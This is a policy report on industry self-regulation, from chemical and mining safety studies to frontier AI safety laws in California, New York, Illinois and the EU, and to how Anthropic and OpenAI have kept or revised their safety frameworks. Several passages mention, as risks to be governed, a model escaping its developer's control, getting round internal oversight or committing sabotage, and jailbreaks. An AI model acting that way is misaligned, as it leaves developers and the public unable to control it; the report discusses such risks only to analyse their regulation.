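Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members might have improved slowly because they faced harder problems. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If a company joins because of political pressure on its New Jersey plant, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unconnected with conditions in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with non-members gives a fairer estimate of the program's effect, provided improvements at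 one plant do not spread to the company's others.

An early version of the study, which covered 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution per employee and, in some analyses, an increase of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution. The final version estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, roughly as much as the average plant's pollution fell over four years. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method, but none of these results suggests that joining made plants cleaner on average.

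The same researchers found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate, 0.66. The first method also showed accidents connected with process safety or breaches of the codes falling by 5.75 per 100 plants, which is odd because these are only some of the accidents in the total. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

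The difference may arise because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and puts its name in the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members would then have had their own reasons to use the advice on accidents. If so, a programme without penalties can help firms do what is already in their interest, as in Coglianese and Lazer's case where acting on a plan pays for itself.

From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,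 found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small improvement. The auditors checked whether a firm had a suitable management system rather than how much it polluted, so a firm could pass without polluting less.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that an effective programme needs both impartial checks and an outside threat, from government or from campaigners. Certification supplied only the checks, whereas the nuclear industry's programme had both. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, had twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear power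 also had fewer companies and less competition.

### Who keeps a promise to audit?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked more closely at the part regulators play. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-policing under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, in return for the chance of lower fines. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities went on to improve their compliance.

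Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

The surveillance result fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which more frequent inspection raises the expected penalty for not carrying out a plan. Surveillance of competitors may help because it assures a firm that its rivals will also have to spend money on compliance, as in the pulp industry.

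The result for threats is harder to reconcile with the model, since a threat should also raise the expected penalty. Short and Toffel suggest that managers partly want to obey the law for its own sake, and that pressure can weaken this motive. A manager who promises an audit to avoid a fine may also think the job is done once the danger has passed. But some of the difference could arise because managers who volunteered without a threat were more committed from the start. If so, threatening them would not necessarily have made them behave worse.

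The firms with bad records, which regulators would most like to reform, were the least likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on managers' sense of duty but cannot replace conventional enforcement. Regulators still have to decide how much punishment to use, and whether too much would discourage the firms that were already trying.

### The turn to prosecution in New South Wales

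The mines inspectorate in New South Wales used almost no punishment until the late 1990s, then began to use it a good deal. Gunningham and Sinclair studied the change in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*. They interviewed ten inspectors, eight union officials, and managers and workers at 13 mines.

Before 1996, inspectors relied on advice and persuasion. In seven years, 33 people died in the state's coal mines, and the inspectorate did not prosecute anyone. Its record at the Baryulgil asbestos mine was worse. Inspectors there routinely warned managers before a visit, which gave them time to hide the worst breaches, and many people later died of asbestos-related diseases. Mining companies were happy with this relationship, and nothing suggests that they distrusted the inspectors.

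In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. An inquiry called for prosecutions, and the miners' union pressed the state government to get tougher. The government set up a separate investigations unit, staffed mainly by former police officers. Between 1999 and August 2008 the authorities won 33 prosecutions, some of them against individual managers.

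Managers objected less to punishment itself than to who was punished. The two companies that had operated the Gretley mine argued that they had relied on a government agency's plans of the old workings, which turned out to be wrong. The court convicted them, holding that they should have done their own research. Many managers concluded that even a conscientious person could be prosecuted after an accident.

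Both sides reported that people then shared much less information. One inspector said that mines had once handed over documents freely, but that managers now refused to talk without a lawyer 10% to 20% of the time. A mining company complained that lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines, because nobody would discuss the causes while a case was open. Some managers became wary of reporting minor incidents. Many inspectors stopped giving advice, in case a company later used it as a defence, and issued formal notices where they would once have talked a problem through.

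Under a management-based rule, the regulator depends on the firm for much of what it knows about hazards, so the firm's openness matters a great deal. Managers who fear penalties may withhold information, just as mine workers may not report a mistake if they expect blame. A regulator can use penalties to force a manager to install a pump, but it is much harder to penalise him for not mentioning a worry.

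The evidence that prosecution made mines more dangerous is weak. Gunningham and Sinclair say there are no credible statistics on its consequences. The long fall in the state's coal mining injuries overlapped with the new policy, so the loss of trust did not obviously stop progress. But the fall doesn't show that prosecution worked, because managers who fear prosecution may report fewer injuries.

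The witnesses also had their own interests. Managers who might face prosecution had good reason to call it counterproductive, while the unions wanted more of it. The inspectors' agreement about the loss of information is more persuasive, though some of them disliked their new role. The mistrust also had a cause besides prosecution, as companies accused the department of breaking informal promises, including one to allow diesel equipment that was not flameproof.

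Good relations between inspectors and a company are not a reliable sign of safety. In the earlier period, the inspectors and the company at Baryulgil got on well in ways that harmed the workers. Some mines still seem to need firm supervision. According to the NZ Herald, inspectors in New South Wales described a few as "woeful" when unsupervised.

### Persuade first, then escalate

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine the two approaches in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should first offer a firm advice, on the assumption that the firm is willing to comply. If the firm does not respond, the regulator moves to warnings and administrative penalties, and finally to prosecution or another severe sanction. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid, with advice at the wide base because regulators should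 use it most often.

Suppose an inspector finds that a mine has not checked its roof supports for a month. She explains the danger and agrees a date for the checks. If nobody has done them when she returns, she issues a formal notice. If the mine ignores that, she stops work in the area, and if managers send the crew back in, she recommends prosecution. She needs only a helpful conversation with willing managers, and shows unwilling ones that each refusal will bring a harsher response.

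*Prosecution for OHS Offences* (Gunningham, 2007), a study of occupational health and safety law in Australian mining, explains why the same severity of enforcement will not suit every firm. Deterrence works best on firms that break the law because doing so is profitable. Firms that see themselves as law-abiding may resent prosecution and put their effort into resisting the regulator. Persuasion alone fails because it gives the regulator no way to compel a firm that won't listen.

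#### Telling the willing from the unwilling

An inspector who had to judge managers' attitudes on a first visit would make many mistakes. If 100 mine managers faced the same fault and 80 were willing to fix it, an inspector who judged correctly 80% of the time would classify 32 managers as unwilling, and half of those would be willing.

The pyramid reduces this problem because willing and unwilling firms respond differently to warnings. Suppose that after each warning, 90% of the willing mines correct the fault, but only 20% of the unwilling ones do. After one warning, 8 willing and 16 unwilling mines still have the fault. After a second, about 1 willing and 13 unwilling mines still have it, so the regulator can use heavier penalties with little risk of punishing a cooperative manager.

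This method depends on the inspector being able to see whether the mine has corrected the fault. If an unwilling firm can satisfy her with a plan that exists only on paper, it will look as cooperative as any other. The method therefore works better for a missing machine guard than for an incomplete hazard analysis.

A gradual response also takes repeated visits. Inspectors in New South Wales saw most sizeable mines about every six weeks, so two rounds of warnings would take about three months. California's workplace inspectors cover so many workplaces that, on average, about 70 years would pass between visits. A regulator with so few staff cannot wait for firms to show whether they will cooperate and has to rely more on penalties that managers have heard about, on complaints or on a firm's past record. Some hazards are also too dangerous for a gradual response. If a mine is about to dig into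 flooded workings, the inspector has to order it to stop, however willing its manager is to cooperate.

Short and Toffel's results suggest that firms with poor records are less likely to keep their promises. If so, a regulator has some reason to begin with more than advice when dealing with such firms. Gunningham similarly wants prosecutors to take a firm's history seriously. A record is only a rough guide, though, because a mine may have a new manager.

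A minority of inspectors in New South Wales already worked in roughly this way, despite their department's tougher policy. One described himself as 80% adviser and 20% policeman. Gunningham and Sinclair found relatively high trust at the mines these inspectors visited. That is encouraging, but cooperative mines may have made it easier for inspectors to be patient, and the researchers did not measure whether those mines became safer.

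#### A sanction that firms believe in

Advice carries more weight if a firm knows it could be penalised for ignoring it. Before Gretley, the inspectorate could prosecute but almost never did, and union members called prosecution a "dead duck". In Queensland, where prosecutions were also rare when Gunningham wrote, the largest fines were $30,000 for a contractor and $3,500 for an individual, too small to matter to a large mining company. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since expulsion was its only serious penalty and no member had been expelled.

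Gunningham thinks a handful of well-chosen prosecutions a year could be enough, because managers respond to the risk they perceive rather than the actual risk. This is plausible in mining, where everyone had heard of Gretley, but it may not hold in larger, more scattered industries. Most managers in the survey that Coglianese describes had not heard of a publicised penalty close to home.

The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter too. According to an NSW Government document on enforcement, Neville Wran, a former premier of the state, saw a gap between issuing notices and full prosecution when he reviewed mine safety. Without a sanction in between, an inspector whose notice has failed must either drop the matter or start a criminal case that may seem disproportionate.

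New South Wales also prosecuted mainly after someone had died or been seriously injured, although the law allowed it to act whenever an employer exposed workers to danger. A mine that had ignored warnings for years could therefore escape prosecution if it was lucky enough to avoid a serious accident, while a careful mine that had a fatal one might be taken straight to court. Gunningham proposes basing the decision on how great the risk was, what the firm had done before and how much its managers were to blame, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would tie punishment more closely to conduct, but the regulator would have to show what managers knew before an accident, and the firm holds much of that evidence.

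## What must frontier AI developers write and follow?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a plan for controlling catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer can meet the requirement to follow its framework more easily by promising little in it. The European Union expects more, because its code of practice calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework that officials can read in full, but developers there also decide how much risk is acceptable.

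### Whom the laws cover and what they require

California acted first. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a company to have a framework if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

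The developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessments, the response to incidents, and the governance that ensures staff carry out everything else. It must describe how the developer secures a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves and that would let a thief run a copy. It must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that one of them gets round the company's oversight.

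New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and any later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act covers the same ten subjects as California's, but the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

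Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses California's list and adds an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the notable difference from the other two laws. Starting on 1 January 2028, developers must have a framework and hire an auditor.

The EU's AI Act covers more developers. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). That is a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue threshold. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate the risks. One way to show this is to sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice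 for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

A signatory's framework must set out and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must divide risks into tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when the developer's models will pass the highest tier they have reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories also agree to use their criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model, to give the people who manage its risks adequate resources, and to promote a "healthy risk culture", although a firm's culture is much harder to check than its budget. The Code therefore deals with governance and culture more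 directly than the American laws do.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 training calculations and over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Over 10^25 training calculations |
| Required content | Ten subjects | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Risk criteria, tiers, safeguards, forecasts and responsibilities |
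| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Minimum level of safety | None | None | None | Risks "acceptable" by the developer's own criteria; framework "state-of-the-art" |
| Who checks | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Private auditor and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Changing it | Publish the new version and reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Record what changed and why; full copy to the AI Office within five business days |
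| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just large enough to need a framework takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

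None of the state laws sets up routine government inspections like those in meat plants, so officials depend heavily on what developers tell them. In California, a developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois require these reports within 72 hours.

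### Why a developer may promise less

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm may refuse to study its hazards if it expects to have to act on what it finds. A large AI developer can't lawfully refuse to write a framework, but it can achieve much the same result by choosing promises that are easy to keep.

Suppose a developer is considering whether to promise a month of outside testing before each major release. The delay would cost it $20 million. If it made the promise but skipped the test, there would be a 20% chance of the Attorney General finding out and winning the full $1 million penalty, so breaking the promise would cost $200,000 on average. A developer that cares only about money would prefer not to make the promise, and would skip the test if it had made one.

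A much larger penalty would solve only part of the problem, because stronger enforcement gives a reluctant developer more to gain by not making promises. If the penalty were $200 million, breaking the promise would cost $40 million on average, so a developer that had made it would carry out the test. But leaving the promise out of the framework would save the developer $20 million instead of $200,000.

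Even a committed developer has some reason to be vague. It may intend to run every test but have to cut one short in an emergency, which would violate a precise promise. Its lawyers may prefer "appropriate testing" to "a month of testing". Vague wording is therefore weak evidence about a developer's motives. But some developers may want a firm promise, because it reassures customers or the safety team can point to it when a sales manager wants to release a model early.

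A meat plant has less room to do this, because it must cite scientific support for its limits and meet any performance standard that applies. The American AI laws require a developer to have thresholds, but they don't require scientific support for them or set a result that the developer's safeguards must achieve.

A developer can also revise its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. If a rival were about to release a better model, the developer could drop its promise of outside testing on 1 March, release its own model on 2 March, and publish the new framework and its reasons on 31 March, within the 30 days that all three state laws allow. This may not be lawful, because the laws also require a developer to publish the framework it follows, and on 2 March the one on its website would still promise the testing. The developer could avoid that doubt by publishing the change before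 releasing the model. The laws require a justification for the change but set no standard for it, so "our competitors do not do this" might be enough.

### What limits weak promises

Developers must address every subject on the list, so they cannot ignore, for example, the risks of internal use. The list does less to make their promises demanding, since a developer could write that it uses outside assessors "where appropriate". New York requires detail, which should make such an answer harder to defend. The New York State Assembly also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act. But the additional duties the act mentions concern reporting and publication, so it is doubtful whether the office could set safety thresholds.

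Publication itself puts some pressure on developers, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and notice when one becomes weaker. But developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A developer therefore can't publish a weak framework and tell the public that it follows a strict one. The ban may make lawyers even more wary of precise claims, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

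Whistleblower protection is useful because part of it applies even when a developer has kept every promise in its framework. In California and Illinois, it covers employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let these employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. Directors and officers must see the reports at least every quarter, unless a report accuses them personally. That could give a board the kind of warning that BP's directors didn't get before the Texas City explosion. But reporting a danger doesn't make it a violation, and New York's amended act has no similar section.

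Other laws still apply as well. If a model injures someone, the developer may face an ordinary lawsuit however little its framework promised.

Illinois's audits should make it harder for developers to break promises unnoticed. The state requires auditors to report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework have enough power to do so. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor might find, for example, that the sales department can overrule a safety manager, a weakness that may not show up in a written framework.

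But the auditor has no duty to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Audits make a broken promise more likely to be noticed, which raises the expected penalty and gives a reluctant developer even more reason to weaken its framework before audits begin in 2028. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. Still, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The developer may also make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

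The EU's Code does most to discourage weak promises, because it requires signatories to keep their frameworks at least state of the art. The AI Office receives full copies, so it can compare them. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, listing any departures and the reasons for them. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, for instance after a near miss involving its own model or a similar one.

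The Code also makes last-minute changes harder by requiring a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix the criteria in advance, so they can't change them just before a release. This may slightly overstate the restriction, since the Code allows updates if the developer records what changed and why.

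"State of the art" is also a relative standard. If four developers test their models for a month and a fifth tests for a day, the AI Office can ask the fifth to explain itself. If all five cut their tests to a day, the office learns much less from comparing them. A developer that finds the standard too demanding can also decline to sign, and the office would then have to judge whatever alternative the developer offered.

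### Does AI suit this kind of rule?

Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based regulation may often be the only practical option for AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which are useful only if engineers know where the road will go, and management-based rules to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore as long as a person holds the other end.

They argue that AI systems and the harms they can cause vary too much for one rule to cover. Their examples include a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian in Arizona, social media algorithms that showed a teenager material about suicide, and an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. A rule designed to prevent one of these would do nothing about the others. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they were written for. If a regulator banned developers from using data on race, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes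 that correlate with race. Models also keep changing, so a rule written for current designs may not fit later ones.

Coglianese and Crum would instead have each firm identify how its system might fail, test it, monitor it in use and revise its precautions. Outsiders could review the firm's plan. They suggest that a reviewer in the Arizona case might have recommended more testing at night, when the crash happened.

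This argument is strongest for AI as a whole. The three state laws cover a few very large companies and a short list of catastrophic incidents, so variety is less of an obstacle to specific rules. A legislature could, for example, set minimum security requirements for model weights without deciding how hiring tools should work. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators can add specific rules where a risk is well defined, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

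Two of the reasons for management-based regulation apply to frontier AI. The technology changes quickly and, as with chemical plants, disasters are too rare to judge firms by. These are good reasons to let developers design many of their own tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide what result is good enough to release a model.

The evidence from other industries is also inconclusive. Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's work on toxic chemicals and Minor and Parrett's work on fruit juice. But AI developers have no way to treat a dangerous capability as reliably as pasteurisation treats juice.

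Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms may "go through the motions", producing the required analyses and plans only for form's sake. They conclude that regulators or other outsiders must audit firms, and that the law must specify what information auditors receive. Where an AI system has already caused trouble, they recommend stricter oversight, with more frequent monitoring or even official approval of the firm's plan. California's law requires neither audits nor prior approval, so it lacks the main protection they recommend. Illinois will require audits, but under both its law and New York's, the main consequence of a bad record is a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations.

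Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises a different objection, that SB 53 doesn't set a standard for what makes a framework sufficient. A developer might define a dangerous capability so narrowly that none of its models ever reaches the threshold, then follow its framework faithfully, and an audit would find nothing wrong. The Attorney General could argue that an almost empty framework is not a "compliant document", but the law doesn't give courts a test for how demanding a framework has to be.

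Supporters of the law can reply that published frameworks will provide evidence for better rules later. The California Legislature declared it wanted a "robust and transparent evidence environment". If officials don't yet know which thresholds and safeguards work, a standard they set now could be too weak or could make developers keep using a poor test. After several years of frameworks and incident reports, a legislature could see which practices work and require them.

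That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, if developers disclose something useful. If the duty to comply leads them to write vaguely, officials will have less to compare. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights counts on its own only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone might go unreported. In the Australian mines, by contrast, reports of near misses were among the most useful warnings.

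Improving the rules also requires someone to turn the evidence into proposals. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. New York's office, starting in 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency, starting in 2029, must also recommend any changes needed to the law as a whole. The promise of better rules later is therefore more convincing in New York and Illinois than in California.

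A legislature could also weaken the incentive to promise less by requiring developers to get official approval before they release an advanced model. A developer with a weak framework might then be unable to release its model, which could lose it far more than the $1 million it now risks in California.

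## Have AI developers kept to their own frameworks?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed models to their own disadvantage, but both have also dropped or narrowed promises, and critics say OpenAI broke one. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's law in February 2026, but critics who reviewed the company's record seven months later reported no penalty. There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta.

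### What the frameworks promise

A developer can follow its framework fully and still do little about risk if the framework promises little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised, at the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish one. Six others had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

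The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped these into four equally weighted areas and scored every framework on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two other researchers checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

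| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

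The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The gap between that row and the median is widest for governance, where companies could improve a great deal without new research.

None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that it had not already listed. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not state what probability of such harm would be too high. No company set a clear numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). Measures against losing control of a model were weaker still, with a median score of 6%. Seven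 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Several companies also measured risk against what their competitors were doing. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that the researchers scored, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a similar clause, but it also required the company to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

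The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the researchers compared a new industry with ones that have managed serious hazards for decades. They also scored what companies promised rather than what they did, and did not judge whether the promised tests were any good. Small differences between companies' scores mean little. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence about a company's practices, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

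### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In October 2024, it admitted several lapses in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what it could do. Others were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

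Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It improved its system for tracking compliance, but it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. A meat plant that misses a chilling limit must likewise fix the cause, but it needs scientific support to double the limit.

Anthropic's missed deadline came to light partly because the company had set a precise date and then reported that it was three days late. A company that sets no testing schedule has no such deadline to miss. Stelling and colleagues later gave Anthropic full marks for specifying how often it would test its models, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this.

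Anthropic made a more important promise about what it would do if its safeguards fell behind its models. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

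Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic instead promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of detailed goals and regular "Risk Reports" that estimate the danger from all its deployed models. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) said that the new version of its policy kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. PC Gamer gave a blunter reason for the change, that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors carry on. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

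The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In its defence, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and version 2.2 already allowed for weaker safeguards if rivals were less careful. But Anthropic could have put that condition in the headline commitment. It changed the rule openly and gave its reasons, but for anyone who had relied on the promise, the result was much the same as if Anthropic had secretly ignored it.

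Anthropic has kept some of its newer promises. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published such a report on Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early. Anthropic chose both commitments itself, and neither required it to give up a product.

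Anthropic has also kept revising its thresholds. Version 3.1 of its policy clarified that the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress refers to progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. That is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity might not double it. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to this threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

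#### A pause without a promise

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, although it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. It moved pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

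This delay is evidence that managers may slow down without a firm rule that makes them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay about how to regulate AI. He writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and the delay was an example of willingness.

A voluntary pause is difficult to evaluate. Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met the standard for resuming, but now the company can largely decide for itself how long to wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay followed one in September that called for a slowdown across the industry. That gave Amodei a reason to make a visible sacrifice, so concern about the next model may not have been the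 only motive, though this doesn't make the delay insincere.

### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, about a month after California's law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

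The dispute is about one cell of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cyber capability, the cell requires strong protection against "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". This requirement does not mention autonomy, but the neighbouring cell, which describes the danger, refers to a model that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods.

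OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

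The critics' reading of the requirement is better, because OpenAI could easily have included the condition in it. But the framework's appendix also allows the company to meet the standard by showing that a model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so good evidence of low autonomy might have been enough even on the critics' reading.

OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. California's law doesn't say how good a developer's tests must be, so a court would have little basis for judging them.

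The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, still described the violation in September 2026 as something "some have claimed". Its authors, who include Calvin, had good reason to mention a penalty if they knew of one.

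### A separate plan for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. By September, it had replaced the Preparedness Framework as the document OpenAI had to follow under California's law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and says that OpenAI risks penalties under California's law for breaking the new one.

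| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches the "Critical" level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use it if it thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
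| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent responsibility |
| Models in internal use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

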